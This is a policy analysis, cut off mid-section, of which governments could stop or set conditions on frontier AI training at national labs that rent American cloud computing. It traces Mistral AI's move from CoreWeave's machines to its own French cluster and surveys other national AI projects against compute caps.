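# Who controls a national AI lab that depends on American cloud computing

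## Background: national AI labs, cloud companies and limits on frontier AI

A national AI lab is an AI company or institute that people identify with one country, whether or not the state owns any of it. France has Mistral AI, and Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have their own labs. Many such labs have trained or run their models on computing capacity ("compute") rented over the internet from American cloud companies. This matters to anyone who wants limits on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, because it is often unclear which government could stop or change a given lab's work.

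Suppose a French lab trains a model in Sweden, on computers that an American company operates. Which of the three states can promise that the training will not happen? The parts of this example are real. EcoDataCenter (2024), a Swedish data-centre firm, announced that it would host thousands of Nvidia chips for CoreWeave, an American "neocloud" (a newer, smaller company that mainly rents out AI chips). In CoreWeave's undated marketing piece *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds*, Mistral's chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, says that Mistral trained its models entirely on CoreWeave's infrastructure. CoreWeave does not say where those machines were, so the Swedish setting is hypothetical. The example is also slightly out of date, because Mistral trained its newest large model in its own data centres, according to IO+'s *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

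In this example, France is the lab's home state, where the lab is registered and headquartered. The United States is the provider's home state, the country of the company that operates the computers or of its ultimate parent. Sweden is the host state, where the data centre is located.

### Training, serving and why labs rent

A model's behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters, or "weights". During training, computers pass large amounts of text or other data through the model, measure the error in its predictions, calculate how a small change to each parameter would reduce that error, and make those changes. A training run repeats this cycle over weeks or months. Serving, also called inference, means running the finished model to answer users' requests, without changing its parameters.

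No single chip could train a frontier model. Mistral Large 4 has a trillion parameters, and Clubic's *Avec Mistral Large 4, l'IA française ose défier GPT-6 Astra* reports that about 4,000 Nvidia chips took two months to train it. One chip would need more than 600 years, even if it had enough memory to hold the model. Developers therefore divide the data and the model among many chips, which must exchange results before the next cycle can begin. A slow connection leaves thousands of expensive chips idle. For this reason, large-scale training with current technology needs chips in one physical place, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Mistral's requirements for a cloud provider also included fast links, according to NVIDIA, which sells them.

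Serving a model is easier to spread across data centres than training one, because one user's request does not depend on another's. A lab can run copies of a model in several data centres and keep the service going if it loses one. More countries can also host serving. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* describes a count of public cloud facilities that found AI chips in 33 countries, but infrastructure for training in only 24 of them. Training and serving can still share machines. CoreWeave sold Mistral software for running both on the same cluster, and a provider that withdrew such a cluster would interrupt both.

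Most labs rent chips because a cluster costs a great deal before it produces anything, and because companies that buy and run chips in bulk do so more cheaply. Chips are also hard to get. Lacroix told DirectIndustry (2025) that even an order of 64 would not reach a small buyer on time. Mistral Large 3, the predecessor of Mistral's newest model, took 3,000 chips, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral 3*. Labs rent mainly from the hyperscalers, the few companies that run cloud data centres at global scale (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google), and from neoclouds such as CoreWeave. Lacroix estimated that doing without infrastructure like CoreWeave's would have delayed Mistral by at least a few months. That estimate comes from a supplier's advertisement, but it gives some idea of how much time a young lab saves by renting.

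### The layers of AI infrastructure

"Whose computers?" has several possible answers, because different companies supply different parts of the service.

| Layer | What the company does | In the example | Home state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Designs and sells the AI chips | Nvidia | United States |
| Data-centre owner | Provides the building, power and cooling | EcoDataCenter | Sweden |
| Operator | Runs the chips and rents out access to them | CoreWeave | United States |
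| Lab | Writes the code, gathers the data, trains the model | A French lab such as Mistral | France |
| Customer | Uses the finished model | Any firm or public body | Any |

One company can appear in several rows. Google, for example, designs chips, runs data centres and trains models. What looks like a single role can also be split between companies, as when one owns a data centre building and another operates the machines inside it.

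A study from the universities of Oxford and Aalto, listed in Chinese as *人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), distinguishes the location of data centres, the nationality of their owners and the nationality of the chip vendors. For the French lab in Sweden, the data centre is in Sweden and the chip vendor is American. Ownership is less clear because the building has a Swedish owner and the computers have an American operator. Verdict's *Mistral AI to invest $1.4bn in Sweden data centre* describes a site at Borlänge, due to open in 2027, which EcoDataCenter will run itself. There, the lab is still French and the host state is still Sweden, but the provider's home state is no longer the United States.

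Location and ownership also bring separate risks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists espionage, sabotage, price rises and political interference as dangers of relying on data centres that are abroad, foreign-owned or both. A government that requires data centres to be in its own country addresses the risks of foreign location but may not address those of foreign ownership.

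In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) think it infeasible for almost any country to own every layer of the AI supply chain, because so few suppliers provide minerals, chips and other inputs. They recommend "managed interdependence", which means mapping the dependencies layer by layer, then spreading them across suppliers and allies. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are among Brookings's donors, a possible conflict of interest in a report that advises against self-sufficiency, but the claim that full ownership is infeasible is hard to dispute. It is therefore more useful to ask which foreign company a national lab depends on, and for what.

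### Territory and nationality

International law recognises several grounds on which a state may claim jurisdiction, or legal authority over people and their conduct. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) applies two of them to data centres. The territorial principle allows a state to claim authority over conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there. The nationality principle allows it to claim authority over its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. An operator can thus serve as a "jurisdictional hook" that gives its home state a legal basis for claiming authority over a data centre in another country.

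All three states in the example have a claim to jurisdiction, and one state's claim does not cancel another's. Sweden has a claim over everything that happens on the site, whoever does it, because the site is on Swedish territory. The United States has a claim over CoreWeave because the company is American, and France has one over the lab because the lab is French. Other states could also have a claim under the "substantial effects" part of the territorial principle if a model trained in Sweden caused harm in their territory.

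The three countries' orders would differ in reach. A Swedish order would apply only in Sweden, so the lab could rent computers in Norway the following month. An American order could bind CoreWeave and every other American provider in every country where they operate, but it could not reach the lab through the operator if the lab had moved to its own machines or to a European firm's. A French order to the lab would apply wherever the lab went, so on paper France is best placed to promise that this lab will not train. However, France is the least able to observe the computers, and it would have to rely on the lab's own word, the operator or the Swedish authorities to know whether the lab was complying.

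Richardson and colleagues stress that a government which claims jurisdiction over a data centre does not thereby control it. Control depends on the government's power to enforce its claim, the company's cooperation and agreements between states. An American order to CoreWeave, for example, would work only if Congress had passed a law that covers the case, an official was willing to use it against a company from an allied country, CoreWeave complied and Sweden did not order the opposite. ITPro's *US cloud 'kill switch' is as dangerous as ransomware, European businesses fear* reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has pledged to go to court to protect European customers from American shutdown demands. A lawsuit may only delay an order, but the delay could be long enough for a two-month training run to finish. Richardson and colleagues expect that Washington would have to negotiate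 its claims with the host countries through operators.

An operator's engineers can also cut off a customer when no government has asked them to, and a court would decide afterwards whether they had the right to do so.

### What a restraint agreement would limit

A restraint agreement is a treaty or understanding under which states limit the training of frontier AI models. The usual form is a cap on training compute, which is the total number of arithmetical operations in a run. Engineers count these in FLOP (floating-point operations), and the calculation is simple:

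training compute = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds of running time

Mistral Large 4 was trained on 4,000 chips for two months, or about 5.2 million seconds. If each chip sustained 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, a round number assumed for illustration, the run used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have forbidden it, while a cap of 10²⁶ would have allowed a run five times as large.

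People who draft such limits are drawn to compute because it is physical. Heim and colleagues point out that outsiders can detect chips, count them and deny people access to them, none of which is easy with ideas or data. Few companies make the chips or operate them in large numbers.

Under a cap, states give up training that their labs could otherwise have done. Negotiators will want to know how much each side is giving up, which is harder to settle when a lab rents its computers from another country's companies. Suppose that France and the United States both sign, and France presents its lab's abstention as a French concession. A third country might answer that Washington could have blocked the training run anyway, so France has given up nothing it really had. The United States might also count the same idle computers as its own concession, and then two states would be claiming credit for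 one sacrifice. Now suppose that only the United States signs. If it can keep the French lab off American-run computers everywhere, the cap restrains France too, at least in part. If the lab can find computers elsewhere, it can train beyond the cap. Heim and colleagues see this danger in any scheme of oversight through cloud providers, and conclude that many countries need to adopt such a scheme, since otherwise the work will move to the most lenient ones.

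### Three kinds of power over a lab

Arguments about who "controls" a national lab often conflate three different powers. The simplest is the power to stop a training run, which requires a way to cut off access to the computers and enough information to identify the right customer.

Setting conditions on a training run is harder than stopping one, because the government needs both a credible threat to stop the run and a way to check that the lab complies. The conditions might require the lab to keep the run below a given size, submit the model for safety tests or not sell it to certain buyers. Heim and colleagues judge that cloud providers could probably tell training from serving, and measure how much compute a customer has used, with information they mostly already have. Providers currently can't confirm what data the lab used, or whether it ran a particular test, without access to its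 code and data. Limits on size are therefore much easier to enforce through a provider than rules about data or testing.

The lab's staff, owners and funders decide what it builds, including which languages the model handles well, what tasks it will accept and whether the weights are published for anyone to download. IO+ reports that Mistral promotes Large 4 for cybersecurity work of a kind that many closed models refuse. An American provider could have stopped such a project by denying it computers, but a refusal alone could not have produced a different model. Whoever can cut off access can gain some influence over design by threatening to do so, since a lab may drop a feature to keep its computers. But this works only on things the lab would rather give up than lose access, and only if whoever makes the threat can see what they are asking the lab to change.

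The powers to stop training and to set conditions on it matter most for a restraint agreement. A government that wants a model in its own language and under its own law cares mainly about the power to choose. Even with full power to choose, it may be unable to guarantee that the training will happen.

### Who decides: two rival answers

One view is that the cloud provider's home government controls the lab. A lab can't train models without computers, American cloud companies must obey American law wherever their machines are, and Washington can act quickly. On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic, an American lab, to suspend foreign nationals' access to its model Claude Fable 5. The order made no exception for allies and offered no appeal, according to Computer Weekly's *Data dive* (2026). Anthropic went further and disabled the model for all users worldwide, according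 to Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty*. Raconteur also quotes Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's CNRS, as saying that many European firms still rely on American clouds for their better scale and performance. If customers stay even after such an order, Washington risks little by threatening to restrict access.

The opposing view is that the provider's home state holds only a veto, which it can seldom use against allies. Its supporters can cite the same episode. Computer Weekly reports that the United States began to lift the ban after weeks of diplomatic fallout, and Reiners (2026) writes in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* that the brief shutoff has fed Europe's appetite for AI sovereignty. Each use of the veto gives allied governments and labs a reason to buy computers that it does not reach. Stated intentions are weak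 evidence of action, however. In a survey of 1,500 British, French and German businesses by Proton, a Swiss competitor of the American providers, two-thirds said they would switch provider if they lost access, but only 44% had a documented and regularly tested continuity plan.

The June order is weak evidence for either side. It concerned a finished American model that its American maker was serving to customers, and it did not take rented computers away from a foreign lab during a training run. An order to cut off a foreign lab would have to go through a cloud provider with a contract to honour, in a host state with its own legal claim, and the lab might have other computers it could use.

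## Tracing whose computers a lab uses: the case of Mistral

An American order to a cloud provider affects a foreign lab only if the lab is using that provider's computers when the order arrives. Finding this out takes some work because labs publish a lot about their models' performance but very little about the computers they use. A lab can also change computers between models, so it is safer to trace each model separately than to assume the lab uses one provider for all of them.

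### What to ask about each model

1. Who owned the chips in the training cluster, and who operated them? The operator can stop a training run directly. An owner that does not operate the chips would first have to take them back.
2. Where did the cluster stand? The answer identifies the host state.
3. Who serves the finished model? That company can interrupt users' access even if it had no part in the training.
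4. Who sells the model? A seller may do no more than list it in a catalogue and take a share of the price.
5. Who paid for the hardware? Lenders and large customers can't switch anything off, but a lab may be unable to keep or replace its chips without their money.
6. Who made the chips? The chip maker and its home state have most influence over chips that the lab has not yet received.

The evidence about whose computers a lab uses is easy to misread. A model sold through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, may have been trained without any Microsoft computers. A company that promises to keep data "in Europe" may still use a data centre run by an American operator. A lab's "own data centre" may be a building owned by someone else, with the lab's chips inside. Companies usually announce capacity in megawatts (MW) of electrical power, and the totals often include sites that do not exist yet.

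When no source names the operator of the computers a lab used, the type of chip can narrow the possibilities. Nvidia's AI chip generations are, in order, Hopper (the H100 and H200), Blackwell (including the GB200 and GB300) and Vera Rubin. If a lab's own cluster contains only Blackwell chips, any model the lab trained on Hopper chips was trained elsewhere.

### Rented computers, 2023 to 2025

Mistral signed its first contract with CoreWeave in 2023, the year the lab was founded. It announced its flagship model, Mistral Large, on 26 February 2024, according to the company. Microsoft secured a deal to offer the model to Azure customers, according to a press report copied at thevergetoday.pages.dev, and Britain's competition authority considered whether the partnership amounted to a merger. A sales agreement does not establish that Mistral trained on Microsoft's computers, and Lacroix, Mistral's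 chief technology officer, later said that the training had happened on CoreWeave's machines.

Much of what people believe about Mistral's dependence is based on Lacroix's statement in a CoreWeave marketing piece. His sentence begins with "[Our models]", and the square brackets mean that an editor replaced his original words. The piece names no models, so he may have meant all of Mistral's models or only one family. It mentions GB200 clusters and two years of work since the first contract, which places it around 2025. Lacroix also compares CoreWeave favourably with the interruptions that Mistral would see "elsewhere", so the lab had probably tried other providers. An earlier CoreWeave post lists Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and the commercial models Small, Medium and Large without specifying where Mistral trained them.

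At most, the statement supports the conclusion that CoreWeave operated the machines for most or all of the models Mistral had finished by about 2025. It can't cover later models.

Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, falls near the edge of that period. The Decoder reports that it was trained on about 3,000 H200s, and NVIDIA confirms that the whole Mistral 3 family was trained on Hopper chips. Mistral had begun installing its own racks, but these held Blackwell chips, whereas CoreWeave had already set up H200 clusters for the lab. CoreWeave is therefore the most likely operator, although neither The Decoder nor NVIDIA names one. Anyone who wants to settle the matter could start with the documentation file available for download on Mistral AI's legal page for the model, *Mistral Large 3.0*.

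Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*, a secondary compilation, describes Mistral's European service as running mainly on Google Cloud in Ireland, with an optional American service under a Californian subsidiary. This account still needs to be confirmed. If it is right, customers who chose Mistral for its European hosting were using a data centre in Europe run by an American company, and the French lab depended on one American company for training, another for serving its models and a third for part of its sales.

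### Mistral's own machines

Mistral announced its own cloud service in June 2025. Mistral AI's *Mistral Compute* (2025) promised tens of thousands of chips and said that the company would keep offering its models through all the leading global clouds. The Decoder's *Mistral AI launches Mistral Compute to deliver private AI infrastructure* reported a first installation of 18,000 Grace Blackwell chips in Essonne, a district south of Paris.

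Mistral also described an AI "platform" that it had built and used to train many of its models. This was most likely software running on rented machines rather than a cluster of its own, because Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud* dates the arrival of the company's first GB200 racks to July 2025, a month after the announcement. According to the same timeline, GB300 chips arrived in December 2025, the GB200 chips were serving live users by February 2026, and the first outside customers joined in March.

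The new cluster is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, in Essonne. *Mistral réunit 722 millions d'euros pour financer l'achat de 13 800 GPU* (Laurent, 2026) describes the site as a data centre that the French firm Eclairion built and Mistral uses. Press accounts that call it Mistral's "own" data centre may be wrong about who owns the building, although Mistral does own the chips.

Who operates the machines is harder to establish. The original plan made Fluidstack the integrator, the company that assembles chips, network and software into a working cluster. Laurent describes Fluidstack as a British firm that has become American. He adds, citing Bloomberg, that it has since turned away from France to invest in the United States, and that Mistral's recent statements mention no industrial partners. Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, a piece of investor research, still named Fluidstack as Mistral's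 partner in 2026. But VentureBeat (2026) reported that Lacroix told a conference in May 2026 about "fixing compute trays and fixing fibers" at the site, which suggests that Mistral's own engineers run the hardware.

If an American company had administrative access to the cluster, the US government would have a basis for claiming jurisdiction inside a data centre that almost everyone describes as French. On the available evidence, Mistral is the operator, and it is unknown what role, if any, Fluidstack still has.

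### The $830 million loan

In March 2026 Mistral borrowed $830 million (€722 million) to buy 13,800 GB300 chips for the Bruyères data center. The Decoder's *Mistral AI borrows 830 million dollars to operate a new data center* lists seven lenders: Bpifrance, BNP Paribas, Crédit Agricole CIB, HSBC, La Banque Postale, Natixis and MUFG. Bpifrance is a French public investment bank, HSBC has a British parent and MUFG is Japanese. None of the lenders is American, so the United States has no obvious power over this financing.

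Mistral did not publish the terms of its debt, so outsiders don't know whether the banks can seize the chips if it misses its payments. If they can, a default could interrupt training as surely as a cloud provider's refusal would, though much more slowly. The Decoder describes the debt as a risk for both Mistral and the banks because Mistral is unlikely to make a profit soon.

The purchase was meant to bring the site to 44 MW. Mistral did not say how much of this the new chips would account for, but a rough estimate is possible. Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique* gives about 10 MW for the 4,000 Blackwell chips on which Mistral trained its newest large model, or 2.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate:

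13,800 new chips × 2.5 kW ≈ 34.5 MW

34.5 MW + 10 MW for the earlier chips ≈ 44.5 MW

The result is close enough to suggest that 44 MW covers both sets of chips together. It also means the whole site is several times larger than the cluster behind Large 4.

It is less clear how many of the 13,800 chips are running. IO+'s *Why Mistral's $830M raise is a win for European autonomy* (2026) forecast that they would come online between April and June 2026. In May, VentureBeat described a 40 MW facility as "existing", but that could refer to the building's power supply rather than to installed chips. In October, Guillaume Lample, Mistral's chief scientist, told Journal du Net that computing capacity bought with money from the company's Series C share sale would arrive only in the following weeks, more than a year after the sale closed in September 2025. The bank loan was a separate transaction,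 so Lample's remark does not settle whether the 13,800 chips are running.

### Where Mistral trained Large 4

The evidence about whose computers Mistral used is much better for Mistral Large 4, released in preview on 6 October 2026, than for earlier models. Journal du Net reports that Mistral trained it in its own computing centre in France, on chips bought with money from its Series B, an earlier share sale. IO+ gives a slightly lower count of 3,800 chips and refers to "European data centres" in the plural. The training almost certainly took place at Bruyères, the only Mistral site that any of these accounts describes as being used to train models.

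The lab and the operator were both French, the cluster was in France, and among the main layers only the chips came from an American company. An order to CoreWeave or Microsoft could not have stopped this training run, but the cluster's modest size limits what Mistral can train there.

This cannot be assumed of every model from 2026. Mistral Small 4 and Medium 3.5 came out in the spring, when Mistral was already training models at Bruyères, but VentureBeat does not specify which ones. It is also unclear whether Mistral still rents from CoreWeave for other work.

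Several companies run Large 4 or sell access to it. Mistral ran the preview on its own European machines, according to Clubic. After Mistral published the weights in late October, Microsoft became the first cloud provider to serve the model, Lautier (2026) reports in Mac4Ever. Anyone with four suitable Nvidia data-centre chips can run a compressed version, but a company that wants to resell access needs a licence from Mistral. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president for science, told Journal du Net that having copies of the weights all over the internet would make it much harder to cut off access. He is right about the finished model, but publishing its weights does not protect Mistral's next training run.

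Mistral AI wrote in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) that most of its customers run its models in their own data centres and cloud environments. Customers who use Mistral's service can choose processing in Europe or the United States, but some limited transfers may still go to subcontractors outside the chosen region. The choice of region therefore does not identify every company involved.

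### Sites that exist and sites on paper

Mistral's announcements cover both capacity that is already running and capacity that is only planned. VentureBeat describes a second French site at Les Ulis, only for serving models, and the Swedish site at Borlänge, which will use Vera Rubin chips. The Swedish investment is €1.2 billion, according to Observer. IO+'s *Microsoft and Mistral deepen ties for European AI sovereignty* (2026) puts Mistral's agreement with EcoDataCenter at 23 MW. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) reports that a much larger site would follow at Fouju, south-east of Paris, where Mistral has secured capacity from the company Campus AI.

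| Site | Host state | Capacity | Status in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel | France | 40 to 44 MW | Running; training models since early 2026, number of working chips unclear |
| Les Ulis | France | 10 MW | Planned to open between July and September 2026; opening unconfirmed |
| Borlänge | Sweden | 23 MW | Planned for 2027 |
| Fouju | France | 96 MW, possibly 200 MW later | Planned for early 2028 |

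Mistral aims to have 200 MW of capacity by the end of 2027 and 1 gigawatt (1,000 MW) by 2030. Bruyères, Les Ulis and Borlänge together come to about 77 MW. Fouju would raise the total to 173 MW, but it is due a few months after the first deadline. To meet its 2027 target, Mistral would need more than 120 MW from other sites or from faster expansion of these sites. The 2030 target is more than twenty times the size of Bruyères, and customers and Mistral's researchers would share that capacity, according to Journal du Net. Neither target helps determine who could stop a training run this year.

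According to IO+, Mistral is planning a 1.4-gigawatt campus in France with Nvidia, the American chip company, and MGX, an Emirati investment fund. La Clé Publique gives the same eventual size for the campus at Fouju, so the two are probably one project. If so, the French site on which Mistral's expansion most depends will have American and Emirati partners.

### Microsoft as a tenant

On 21 July 2026 Microsoft and Mistral announced a "multibillion-dollar" agreement on computing capacity in Europe. Microsoft (2026) describes something closer to a lease than to the investment or loan that Dastin's headline, *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, could suggest. Mistral adds thousands of Vera Rubin chips, and Microsoft commits to using part of the capacity. Azure customers will be able to develop software in Mistral's data centres in France. Microsoft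 was already a shareholder in Mistral but receives no new shares under this agreement.

Before, Mistral was a tenant on American machines. Now an American company will be a tenant on Mistral's.

Microsoft gains capacity in Europe when it is short of capacity, and another supplier of models alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Scott Bickley, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Observer that the deal strengthens Microsoft's bargaining position with those two companies. Patience (2026), in *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties. Sovereignty, or Just Optionality?*, notes that Microsoft presented the arrangement as one of several options for customers worried about sovereignty. Neither motive requires Microsoft to control what Mistral trains.

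The agreement replaces part of Mistral's old dependence with a new one. As Mistral's landlord, CoreWeave could have ended a training run in an afternoon by cutting off access. Microsoft, as a tenant, has no such power over the chips Mistral uses itself. If Microsoft left, those chips would keep running and Mistral would have spare ones, but it would lose the income that was supposed to pay for them. Mistral would still owe the repayments, while the chips would quickly lose value as new generations arrived.

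Asked about the stock-market troubles of the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, warned against taking on too much debt for costly equipment that soon goes out of date, according to Zonebourse's *IA : Arthur Mensch pointe deux goulets d'étranglement majeurs*. Mistral faces a similar risk. Its revenue was running at just over $400 million a year at the start of 2026, about half the size of its March loan, though it was aiming for €1 billion for the full year. A contract worth several billion dollars would be very large compared with either revenue figure, even if spread over many years.

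Microsoft would therefore mainly influence Mistral's next purchase of chips. This influence is poorly suited to enforcing a restraint agreement, because it can't stop a particular training run and takes months to have any effect. It could still be useful in bargaining, since a lab that needs one customer's money to finance its next cluster may hesitate to build something that customer dislikes.

The strength of that influence depends on terms the companies have not disclosed. Microsoft declined to state the dollar amount (Tolomia, 2026, *Microsoft is deepening its Mistral partnership with a multibillion-dollar AI infrastructure deal*), and Mensch declined to give Reuters any specifics. The joint press release omits the exact number of chips, the site, the start date and the length of the contract. It is also unknown whether Microsoft pays in advance, whether it owes a minimum sum regardless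 of use, and who gets the chips first when there are too few. Microsoft describes a shared platform for training and serving, so if Microsoft has priority, Mistral may have to wait for chips to train its own models.

### Selling capacity before building it

Three weeks after the Microsoft announcement, Mistral introduced European Compute Units, a way for European customers to buy computing capacity years ahead. A customer commits money now and later converts the commitment into access to data centres that Mistral has yet to build. Customers commit for around five years with no early exit, according to an interview with Lacroix cited in Stanciuc (2026), *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*. Mistral can then show lenders that it has buyers, while the buyers carry much of the risk that the capacity arrives late or not at all.

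The first five are ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines; Amadeus, a Spanish travel-technology company; and three French institutions: the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts. Their commitments should make Mistral less dependent on Microsoft, but Mistral's announcement gives no amounts, so it is impossible to say by how much.

Stanciuc points out that ASML is also a major investor in Mistral, so its order is weak evidence of demand on the open market. ASML can influence the lab both as an owner and as a customer that has already committed its money. Similarly, the French state has legal authority over Mistral and now also has commercial ties to its computers through Caisse des Dépôts, a state financial institution, and Bpifrance, a public bank.

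Selling shares has brought Mistral money with fewer conditions than loans. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion, with Samsung Electronics, the Scaleup Europe Fund and the investment firm PSG Equity among the main investors. cash.ch's *Deutsche Telekom beteiligt sich an Mistral AI* reports that Deutsche Telekom has since taken a stake and that ASML became the largest shareholder in 2025. Observer lists several American venture-capital firms among the earlier backers. Shareholders can't demand repayment as a lender can, but they may have a say in what the lab builds next.

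### Who could interrupt Mistral's work

The effects below are estimates for autumn 2026. They assume that one company withdraws while the others stay.

| Layer | Company | Home state | What its withdrawal would interrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Nvidia | United States | New chips and replacement parts; installed chips would keep working for a time |
| Data-centre building, in use | Eclairion | France | Training and serving at Bruyères-le-Châtel |
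| Data-centre building, planned | EcoDataCenter | Sweden | The expansion at Borlänge |
| Operator of Mistral's own cluster | Mistral, on the available evidence | France | Training of the largest models, and Mistral's own service |
| Earlier operator | CoreWeave | United States | Nothing in the training of Large 4; any work that Mistral still rents machines for |
| Provider of rented servers | Google, unconfirmed | United States | Possibly part of Mistral's European service |
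| Seller and additional server | Microsoft | United States | Access through Azure; customers could turn to Mistral or run the open weights |
| Lenders | Seven banks | France, United Kingdom, Japan | Future borrowing; the effect on existing chips depends on unpublished loan terms |
| Tenant of new capacity | Microsoft | United States | Income for expansion; no training run directly |
| Advance buyers | ASML, Amadeus, Capgemini, CMA CGM, Caisse des Dépôts | Netherlands, Spain, France | Income for expansion, although they have no early exit |

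## How many labs and data centres depend on American operators

Mistral went from renting American-run machines to running its own in about three years. The large surveys of AI infrastructure don't show how many other national labs have done the same, because they count data centres, cloud locations and government projects rather than labs. They do give an idea of how common American operators are outside the United States, though the figures depend on what each survey counted.

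### Five national projects

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, keeps an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists each project's partners and, where public, its chips. Five of its entries show how much the arrangements differ.

| Project | Country | Who runs or hosts the machines | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
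| A.X K1, a language model | South Korea | Not stated | 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia H200s |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | United Arab Emirates | Oracle, an American company | More than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwells |
| Adastra 2, part of a supercomputer | France | CINES, a French public computing centre | 112 AMD MI300As |
| 1HealthAI, in development | Spain | CESGA, a computing centre in Galicia | Not specified |
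| African Compute Initiative, in development | South Africa | University of Cape Town | Not disclosed |

A.X K1 is the only model among the five. SK Telecom, a South Korean telecommunications company, led the consortium that trained it from scratch over about 73 days. The South Korean government supported the work with grants, but SK Telecom procured the chips itself. "Procured" could mean bought or rented, and the index does not name an operator. All the listed partners are South Korean, which makes an American cloud operator less likely. However, the list leaves out Nvidia, whose chips were used for the training, so it may also omit an operator.

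The Abu Dhabi cloud is the clearest case of dependence. Oracle operates it, so the United States has the same kind of claim there that it would have over CoreWeave in Sweden. This is true even though the cloud is in the UAE, uses infrastructure from the Emirati company G42 and has the Abu Dhabi government as its lead sponsor. One of its selling points is that sensitive government data will not leave the emirate. The cloud has about as many chips as Mistral used to train Large 4. The entry describes it as being for both training and serving, but names no lab that trains there.

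No American company operates Adastra 2, although one designed its chips and another, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, built the system. Adastra 2 is small, with 112 chips to Mistral's 4,000. If the chips were equally fast, a training run that took Mistral two months would take almost six years on Adastra 2, and academic and industrial researchers would have to give up their time on the machine. The South African project is even less ambitious, with a grant of about $4.2 million and a target of 100 users in its first year. A government can have full legal authority over such machines and still be unable to train a frontier model on them.

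### How much training national projects do

Few national projects attempt a frontier model. Most governments that want their own model start from one with published weights and fine-tune it, or continue training it on a smaller set of local data. Of the 25 model projects in the index that disclose their starting point, 14 used Llama, made by the American company Meta.

Fine-tuning costs a fraction of what training from scratch does, so a lab can do it on a modest cluster and has less need for a hyperscaler. The lab does depend on the original model's developer, but nobody can switch off weights it has already downloaded. Kazakhstan's national model, AlemLLM, has a closer tie to a foreign developer. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), the Chinese lab 01.AI gave direct technical support, and the model reportedly builds on a proprietary Chinese one. An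 American order to a cloud company would not affect that relationship.

About 40% of the model projects that CNAS tracks now train from scratch, because more governments fear losing access to foreign suppliers. Two-thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters. A common rule of thumb gives a sense of the computing involved:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters in use × units of text ("tokens") processed

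Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens would take about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters but uses only 33 billion of them for any one token. It was also trained on about 10 trillion tokens, so the rule gives roughly 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An estimate based on the number of chips, assuming the same speed per chip as in the earlier estimate for Mistral Large 4, gives an upper limit just under 10²⁵ FLOP.

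A cap at 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore not have restricted A.X K1 or most of the other national models. For a restraint agreement, the operators that matter are those serving the few labs that train near the cap or plan to. Many of the projects that governments call "sovereign AI" are far below it.

### Conditions attached to access: the Emirati case

The United Arab Emirates is one of the few countries with enough money to reduce this dependence. It and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of the public investment in the CNAS index, which includes both money already spent and money only promised. The best-known example of a foreign AI company accepting conditions in return for American technology is also Emirati.

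Microsoft's 2024 deal with G42 included assurances. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* describes a wider bargain that excluded Chinese technology from the Emirates in exchange for Nvidia and Microsoft products. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* reports that an unnamed Emirati firm, probably G42, agreed to avoid Chinese technology in return for Nvidia chips. Both articles draw on New York Times reporting, so neither independently confirms the other.

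The reported bargain restricted whom the firm could buy from. It did not stop a training run, and neither article mentions any limit on how large a model the firm could train or what the model could do. A restriction on suppliers is easier to check than one on training data, because an inspector can see whose equipment is in a rack.

A chip maker loses most of its leverage once it delivers the chips, but a promise made in return for cloud access stays enforceable for as long as the customer needs that access. This gives Washington a reason to prefer that American companies rent out computing abroad instead of only selling chips, and it gives a foreign lab a reason to prefer buying its own chips.

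Since then American involvement has grown. Oracle's cloud in Abu Dhabi, announced in November 2025 with a budget of $3.54 billion, uses G42's infrastructure. But CNAS names the Emirates among five countries where government-backed projects have used Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. This is not necessarily a breach, because a promise by one firm would not bind every Emirati lab and Qwen's weights are free to download. It does suggest that conditions on hardware are a poor way to control which models people build on.

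The Emirates got something in return for giving up one supplier, so they were not merely giving in to pressure. A country with two possible suppliers can bargain. *Weaponised interdependence in a bipolar world* (Lehdonvirta et al., 2025), a statistical study of where American and Chinese companies have built large cloud data centres, finds that economic forces and the host countries' own strategic interests explain the pattern better than great-power rivalry does. The study concerns cloud data centres in general and not AI labs, but the Emirati exchange fits its findings well.

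### The 775 projects outside the United States

Richardson and colleagues made the most direct attempt to count American operators abroad. They wanted to know how often a data centre's operator gives a foreign government a legal claim over it. They searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them, with a total investment of about $360 billion. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024.

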